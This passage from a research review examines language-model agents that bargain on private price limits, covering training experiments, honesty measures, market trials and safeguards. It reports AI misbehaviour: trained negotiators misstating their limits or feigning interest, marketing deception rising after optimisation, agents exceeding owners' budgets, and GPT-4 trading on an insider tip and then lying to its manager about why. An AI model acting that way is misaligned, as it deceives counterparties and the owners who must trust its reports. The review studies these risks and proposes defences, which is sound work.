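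Buyer training also helped in the other three conditions, though less than in the training condition. When neither side knew the other's limit, the buyer's average profit rose by 14.1 points with GRPO and 9.5 with CISPO. Seller training, in contrast, lowered the seller's own profit in that condition by 10.2 points with GRPO and 28.4 with CISPO, and lowered the buyer's by about 50 points with both methods. The seller always knew how much the buyer could pay during training, so it may have learned to ask for roughly that amount, and it probably asks for too much without that information.

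The size of these losses is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. Since the two shares in a deal add up to one, the changes in the buyer's and the seller's average profit should add up to the change in the deal rate. For the CISPO seller in its training condition, the profit changes add up to −47.6 points, but the reported change in the deal rate is −27.8 points.

Each trained model and its untrained counterpart played the same scenarios with the same limits, so the differences between them can't come from one having drawn easier scenarios. However, the researchers played each scenario 40 times and report about 320 pairs for each condition, so the test covered only about eight products. The very small p-values show that the results hold for these products, but they are much weaker evidence that the results would hold for others.

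### One model in both roles

In the joint experiment, a single version of Qwen3-8B plays both the buyer and the seller while it trains. For each scenario, the software randomly chooses the information condition and which role earns the reward. Afterwards, the researchers had the trained model play the buyer or the seller against an untrained opponent, and then both roles at once. The table gives the change in the seller's share of completed deals, in percentage points:

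| Trained model plays | Full information | Buyer unaware | Seller unaware | Both unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| Seller, GRPO | +11.8 | +8.7 | +23.1 | +17.8 |
| Both, GRPO | +7.4 | +1.2 | +18.8 | +15.3 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −6.2 | −12.2 | −4.8 | −8.7 |
| Seller, CISPO | +10.9 | +9.4 | +24.2 | +27.4 |
| Both, CISPO | +5.6 | −4.0 | +21.5 | +22.5 |

The model learned to raise the price as a seller and lower it as a buyer, but its effect as a seller was usually much larger. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore say that self-play favours the seller, but with the trained model on both sides, the seller gained about 20 points when it was the uninformed side and almost nothing when the buyer was uninformed. The model also had its largest effect as a buyer when it didn't know the seller's limit. Training seems to have strengthened the advantage that uninformed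 agents already had, which fits the explanation based on extreme opening offers.

Self-play also reduced the gains from trade. In the seller-unaware condition, untrained agents realised 90.0% of the possible gains and the CISPO agents 83.1%. The seller's average profit rose by about 15 points, while the buyer's fell by 22. Across the conditions where at least one side lacked information, the trained model realised 4 to 14 points less than the untrained one when it sold to an untrained buyer or played both roles. The theorem on private information can't explain these losses, because every pair could have traded at the fixed price.

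Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the result as a "one-sided equilibrium", but they didn't test whether either side could do better with another strategy. At least some of the trained buyers could have done better. In one published conversation over a bag of salt, the trained buyer pays $6.50 although its limit is $6.17. It would have been 33 cents better off refusing the deal, so the pair can't be playing an equilibrium in that case.

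When the trained model played both sides and neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's honesty score hardly changed with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO, while its credulity rose by about 0.15 with both methods. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw a similar rise in trained buyers' credulity across about ten training runs. This small rise goes against the expectation that training for profit would make an agent more suspicious.

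### Less honest, or just more expensive?

The salt conversation also raises a problem for the honesty scores. The seller's limit is $4.52 and the buyer's is $6.17. The untrained seller offers to discuss "a deal that works for both of us" and asks for $5.50, while the untrained buyer immediately bids its full limit. They trade at about $5.84, and the judge gives both the same honesty score of 2.

The seller trained by self-play with CISPO uses equally bland language, saying it wants "a fair price that benefits both parties", but it asks for $7.00. The judge gives this seller 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit. The published message contains no such lie, so the judge may have treated the high price as one. The seller could also have lied in the second round, when the deal closed, because the paper prints only the first.

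Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the failure lies in the offers, not the language, which makes their conclusion about honesty harder to interpret. A seller who names an asking price makes no claim about their minimum, so if training changed mainly the offers, a score meant to measure truthfulness should have changed much less.

To check that training caused the drop in honesty, the researchers also had the judge rate the untrained opponents. When the buyer was trained with GRPO, the untrained seller's scores changed by at most about 0.11, compared with 0.35 for the trained buyer. With CISPO, the untrained seller's honesty fell by 0.10 and 0.12 in the two conditions where the judge rated it, so the researchers consider the GRPO result cleaner. These controls make it unlikely that the judge simply gave everyone lower scores in tougher negotiations. But they don't show whether the judge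 gave the trained agent lower scores for its words or for its prices, because only the trained agent had learned to make different offers.

The controls in the seller experiment are less reassuring. The untrained buyer's credulity score rose by 0.46 when it faced the GRPO seller, although the buyer itself hadn't changed. It may have responded differently to the trained seller's messages, or the judge may have rated it as more gullible because it paid more. But the score hardly changed against the CISPO seller, which got even higher prices, so the judge can't be basing the score on the final price alone.

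Removing the ranks from the reward provides further evidence. The researchers trained the buyer again on the raw scores, with everything else the same:

| | GRPO with ranks | GRPO without | CISPO with ranks | CISPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in buyer's share of completed deals | +45.4 points | +36.5 points | +45.9 points | +39.9 points |
| Change in buyer's honesty | −0.35 | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.18 |

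The main effects don't depend on the ranks, and with GRPO, removing them didn't significantly change any of the untrained seller's scores. With CISPO, honesty dropped only half as much without ranks, although the buyer's prices improved nearly as much as with them. If the judge were rating only prices, the honesty scores and prices should have moved together, so something else about the conversations must have differed, perhaps the messages or the opening offers.

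It is unclear how much of the measured dishonesty comes from the agent's messages rather than its prices. The researchers could find out by showing the judge the same conversations with the prices removed, or by combining the trained agent's prices with the untrained agent's messages. Claims such as "I can't go below $2.30" don't need a judge, because a program can compare the stated minimum with the real one and count the lies.

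A judge's rating is also an imperfect substitute for human judgment. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five automatic measures of deception with the ratings that 20 people gave to 60 conversations. A model's rating of each message on a five-point scale had the weakest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.58. Asking the model whether each message was deceptive raised the correlation to 0.67.

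The best measure, with a correlation of 0.79, was *belief misalignment*, which is how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are after a conversation than before it. In the bread example, the buyer might initially put the seller's limit at $1.78, the middle of the range it was given. The real limit is $1.32, so the buyer is off by 46 cents. If it believes the claim about $2.30, its error grows to 98 cents. This measure would also count a high asking price as misleading if the buyer drew the wrong conclusion from it. It would not count a lie that nobody believed, so a count of false statements would still be useful alongside it.

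### Negotiators that feigned interest

It was already hard to tell a tough offer from a lie before today's language models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, and the full set was worth ten points to each. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward one network for the points it earned. They kept its partner fixed because the networks' messages stopped resembling human language when both learned at once.

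Lewis and colleagues report that their models had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. In the example they print, the model gets five points for each of two hats and nothing for the four books and the ball. It first offers the other player the ball and asks for everything else. When the other player refuses, the model asks for just the hats and gives up the books as if this were a concession. The model scores all ten of its possible points, and the other player scores six.

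The model's messages never state that the books have any value to it. It feigns interest only by asking for them, much as the salt seller misleads only by asking for $7.00. Whether the two agents are deceptive depends on whether a misleading demand counts as deception, since neither makes a false statement in the printed evidence. Lewis and colleagues don't count how often the model used this tactic before and after training. Their example comes from a version that simulates possible continuations of the conversation before each message, so planning could have produced the tactic without reinforcement learning.

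Their tests with people show another cost of training against a fixed partner. The scores below count failed deals as zero.

| Version of the model | Score against its imitation-trained partner | Score against people | Deals closed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
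| All three | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

In Lewis and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the model's score against the partner it had trained with but lowered it against people, with or without planning. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept repeating the same demand. Those networks are far weaker than current language models, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained seller had a similar problem. Its tactic worked in training, when it knew the buyer's limit, but lost money when it no longer knew that limit.

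Research on advertising suggests that training models for success can change what they say. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win sales in a simulated market. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Deceptive marketing consists of claims about a product, so a change in asking prices probably doesn't explain this result. The result makes it more plausible that Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents also became less truthful, but it doesn't show by how much.

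The choice of reward can also make a model less deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to persuade a buyer to visit a house, using a reward that penalised belief misalignment. The trained model's misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard model of the same size, a reduction of 77.6%. Its task score was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The researchers don't consider this a significant sacrifice, though a seller might. The results varied widely between conversations.

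## Risks of agents that trade on private information

Someone who lets an agent bargain for them has to tell it their limit, and usually can't watch what it does with that number. The agent may reveal the limit, get a worse deal against a stronger agent, or lie about the limit on its owner's behalf. It may also act on information it has no right to use. Most of the evidence on these risks comes from models that weren't trained to bargain.

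### Buyers that reveal their budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell cars, houses and electronic devices. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers prompted the buyer not to reveal that budget unless necessary.

Many buyers readily revealed their budget when the seller asked. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, the seller sometimes raised its price above retail to match, and the buyer accepted. Four of the nine models overpaid in this way: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen2.5 models. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini didn't. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations but didn't count the disclosures, so it is unclear how many overpayments happened because the buyer had revealed its budget.

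A buyer can also reveal its budget by conceding early. Buyers with the largest budgets got average discounts almost nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to buyers accepting any price within their budget instead of pushing for a better one. Part of the gap is unavoidable, however, because a buyer whose budget equals the wholesale cost can't accept a small discount without overspending.

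### Working out a limit from offers

An agent that never mentions its limit still reveals something about it through its offers. In the linear equilibrium of the sealed-bid game, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. Anyone who knows this rule and sees a bid of 0.617 can work out that v is 0.8. By then the deal is settled, but the seller could use that knowledge the next time the two sides met.

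Real bargainers don't follow a known formula. Cui and Yu, in *Inferring Private Valuations from Behavioral Data in Bilateral Sequential Bargaining* (2023), therefore assume only that a seller never asks for or accepts less than its limit, and never refuses a final offer above it. Each negotiation then gives a range for the limit. Suppose a seller negotiates with three buyers over copies of the same lamp:

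| Buyer | Seller's asking prices | Buyer's last offer | Seller's reply | Seller's limit must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60, $50 | $38 | Refuses | $38 to $50 |
| 2 | $60 | $42 | Accepts | at most $42 |
| 3 | $60, $55 | $35 | Refuses | $35 to $55 |

Only limits from $38 to $42 fit all three negotiations.

To narrow down a seller's limit, Cui and Yu train a neural network to predict how sellers with different limits reply to offers. Suppose a seller's limit is equally likely to be $38, $40 or $42, and the network gives the seller's replies a probability of 1%, 2% or 3% under those respective limits. Bayes' rule divides each figure by their sum, which makes the three limits 17%, 33% and 50% likely, so the method picks $42.

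In simulated negotiations with limits between $10 and $98, the estimates were typically off by a little under $4, compared with about $6.50 when taking the middle of each range. The method was also tested on 358,641 negotiations from eBay, where sellers can set secret thresholds for accepting or declining offers automatically. The estimates fell between those thresholds 77.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the middle of the range. This is weaker evidence, because eBay doesn't record the sellers' actual limits and an estimate can easily fall between widely spaced thresholds.

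The assumption about refused offers often fails for a tough seller. If the lamp seller's real limit was $30 but it refused $38 in the hope of a better buyer, the method would estimate that limit $8 too high. The sellers that Green and Plunkett trained on eBay data rejected most first offers, so hard bargaining may hide an agent's limit from this method as well as raise the price it gets.

The method also needs records of many negotiations by the same seller. Cui and Yu left out sellers with few recorded decisions because inferring their limits is nearly impossible. The method therefore poses little risk to someone selling one bicycle and more to a shop whose agent haggles thousands of times. The marketplace already has the shop's records, and a competitor could collect its own by sending many buyers.

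Language models could make it easier to infer a bargainer's private limit from how it bargains. Cui and Yu's eBay data doesn't include true limits, but anyone can give a publicly available model thousands of different limits and record how it bargains under each. An agent built on that model would probably bargain in much the same way. None of the studies described here has tried this.

### When one side has the better agent

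Zhu and colleagues also measured how much money an owner loses by using a weaker agent. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared the seven pairings below on 39 cases in which all of them reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with R1 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
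| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The paper reports that weak sellers earn 9.5% less on average, but this figure is for revenue, and the loss of profit is larger in percentage terms. If an item costs the seller $80 and a strong agent would sell it for $100, a price 9.5% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50. The average price is more than $1.2 million in every pairing, so the last column mostly reflects the most expensive properties. All of these models are now old, and GPT-3.5 was already far behind the others when the study appeared.

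Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The employees' agents then posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel without asking the employees to approve anything.

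The researchers ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the actual goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

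For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Each person also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. In the most striking example, the same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

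Another published comparison exaggerates the gap. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. The estimated difference for the same item is only $2.45, so the rest probably comes from differences in what the two groups bought. Anthropic notes that even the same-item estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

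The participants barely noticed any of this. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they had bought and sold with Opus higher, and 11 preferred their Haiku result.

This doesn't show that people can't tell the difference, because the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant. People also ranked whole sets of purchases, and getting an item they liked may have mattered more to them than saving $2. But they could compare all four results, while an ordinary user would see only one and have even less basis for judging it.

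Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so these results may not hold in a more competitive market.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which language models act for up to 100 customers. The models search among 300 businesses, ask about prices and services, and place orders. The customer gains only if the order meets every requirement, and the score is the order's value minus its price.

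The abstract reports that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave businesses that replied quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Accepting the wrong deal can therefore cost an agent's owner more than haggling badly over the right one.

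If owners can't judge their agents from the results, someone else has to test them. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents on marketplace negotiation and meeting scheduling, and scores them partly on how much value they secure for their users.

### Is it wrong to misstate a limit?

People who defend bluffing often compare it to poker, where everyone expects it and so nobody relies on what the others say. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their rules for lawyers, reflect a similar view. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to someone other than the client. Under the official comment, estimates of price or value and statements of a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as such statements.

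Under this convention, a lawyer ordinarily doesn't break the rule by saying that a client won't take less than $230,000 when the client would take $132,000. The Claude Opus 4.7 seller made the same kind of statement when it said it couldn't go below $2.30 for bread, though its limit was $1.32. Inventing a competing offer or a wholesale invoice is different, because it misstates a fact that the other side might reasonably rely on.

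Bargaining experiments often set the seller's limit equal to its cost or to a price available elsewhere, which blurs the line between misstating intentions and misstating facts. If the true number is below $2.30, a seller who says "I won't sell for less than $2.30" is misstating its intentions, while one who says "I paid $2.30" is making a false statement of fact about the same number. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give either lie the lowest score on their honesty scale, so the scores can't be used to tell how often agents go beyond what the legal convention tolerates.

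The comparison with poker justifies bluffing only if the listener knows to discount what they hear. The uninformed agents in that study tended to trust the other side, and a shopper chatting with a store's agent may not expect it to bluff. The comparison is therefore a weaker defence of bluffing by these agents than of bluffing between two experienced lawyers.

Rule 4.1 applies to lawyers, not to software. A lawyer who lets an agent negotiate for a client is still responsible for supervising it, but the rule covers only false statements that the lawyer makes knowingly. An agent's owner who asked only for a good price may not know that the agent lied. This is a realistic problem because training can lead agents to make false statements that nobody requested.

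Existing law can make a business liable for its software's statements, so Anthropic goes too far when it writes that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require an intent to deceive, after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy, so the case doesn't settle whether a business is liable when its agent bluffs about the lowest price the business will accept.

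### Information the agent may not use

A buyer may use its own price limit when deciding what to bid, but some other information is prohibited, such as advance knowledge of a merger that would move a company's share price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite an early experiment on trading on such information by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

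In that experiment, GPT-4 managed shares for a fictional firm under pressure to improve its results. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and knew that management disapproved of insider trading. In many runs it bought the shares anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the purchase. Nobody had trained or told it to do this. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a later model, Llama-3.3-70B, also concealed insider trading in a version of the scenario.

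Both results come from a single fictional situation that researchers designed to create pressure, so they show that such behaviour can occur but not how common it is. Both models are also well behind current ones.

Training agents to maximise profit could make the problem worse in bargaining. Suppose one company's agent acts for many shoppers and learns from one of them the lowest price a certain seller will accept. A reward based on surplus share would favour using that knowledge for the next shopper, even if the seller had disclosed it in confidence. The main training studies don't test this. Their agents know the other side's limit only when the researchers put it in the prompt as information the agents could use.

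### Limits enforced in code

The simplest remedy is a program that blocks any offer or acceptance worse than the owner's limit. Prompts alone don't guarantee that an agent stays within the limit. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers to reject deals above budget, but Qwen2.5-7B still had an out-of-budget rate of 11.8%, and even GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had rates of 2.2% and 3.0%. Some of these violations may be measurement errors, since GPT-4o had to read the conversations to find the price and decide whether the two sides had agreed. For the program to check offers reliably, agents must submit them separately from the conversation.

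Liu and colleagues used such a check on the seller when they trained their buyer. They didn't test training without it, but a correct check makes sales below cost impossible. It would also have protected the weak sellers that sold to o3 at a loss, and the buyers that lost money to the seller Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained.

The check works only if it enforces the right limit. In the games where buyers overpaid, the budget was 20% above the retail price, so buyers could pay more than retail without breaking any limit. A buyer who can get the item elsewhere at the retail price has no reason to pay more, whatever their budget. The program should therefore enforce the budget or the retail price, whichever is lower. Even then, it prevents only losses, and a stronger seller can still take nearly all the gains.

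Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a program that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. For example, it rejects an offer that refers to an expired deadline and flags one that is worse for the sender than the sender's previous offer. It doesn't check an owner's price limit, though that could be added as a rule.

In their main test, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values the first good at two points a unit and the second at one, and the other agent has the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it values more, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. The researchers ran 30 negotiations for each model and set of rules:

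| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

The figures are the average share of the maximum in completed deals. The smaller model did little better than an even split under any of the rules. The larger model improved with the fixed format, but adding the checks didn't help it further.

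Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the checks made the results more consistent for both models. The standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for the smaller model, but only from 6.6 to 5.8 for the larger one, which could easily be chance with 30 negotiations in each condition. In a third task, three agents had to agree on who does which job, and they succeeded in only one of 24 attempts.

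### Changing what training rewards

A penalty in the reward can teach an agent to respect its limit without a separate program. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer with such a penalty, and it almost never exceeded its budget. They didn't train a buyer without the penalty for comparison, so the size of the penalty's effect is uncertain. Bergemann and colleagues recommend a penalty for losses but didn't test one.

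These penalties protect only the trained agent. Protecting the other side requires a cap on the reward. The reward used by Miceli-Barone and colleagues had no cap, so sales at a loss to the buyer earned extra reward. Capping the score at 1 would remove that extra reward, but such a sale would still score as well as any other. A better reward would score it no higher than a failed negotiation. The study doesn't test either change.

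Miceli-Barone and colleagues also call for honesty constraints or explicit training against deception before anyone deploys such agents, but they don't test either. In the closest test, Abdulhai and colleagues penalized their model for misleading a house buyer, which made it much less deceptive but lowered its task score by about a quarter. It is unknown whether the score would drop by a similar amount in haggling over a price.

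For price bargaining, the penalty could be simpler. The training software could check each price limit an agent states against its real limit and subtract points for a lie, but it shouldn't penalise silence or a low bid. The main weakness is that an agent could learn to mislead without naming a number, for instance by calling a generous offer "a bit tight".

### A neutral intermediary

Instead of haggling, the buyer could privately report the most it would pay, and the seller the least it would accept, to an intermediary that sets the price, like Myerson and Satterthwaite's mediator. The agents would then have no reason to send each other false claims, and skill at haggling would be less of an advantage.

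A mediator that collects both owners' private limits can't complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Its rule also depends on knowing how those limits are distributed, and both owners have to trust it with theirs.

None of the studies described here has had language models bargain through such a mediator. The nearest evidence is Albayaydh and Zhao's three-bidder auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is optimal under this rule. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B bid its value of 90 only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

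The paper concludes that whether a mechanism guarantees honesty depends on which model uses it. The auction tests this only mildly, because the closest rival valued the item at only 65. The smaller model won every time, and its inaccurate bids probably cost it nothing. A mediator between a buyer and a seller would be a harder test, since a small misreport can change the price or stop a trade.

A mediator doesn't fully prevent leaks either. In the uniform example, it sets the price at (v + c + 0.5)/3. If the buyer's value v is 0.8 and the seller's cost c is 0.2, they trade at 0.5. The buyer knows v and the price, so it can calculate the seller's exact limit, c = 3 × 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.2. In repeated dealings, the buyer could use that limit the next time, and a seller who expects this has a reason to misreport from the start. A fixed price of 0.5 would reveal only which side of 0.5 each limit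 lies on, but it would realise 75% of the possible gains instead of 84%.
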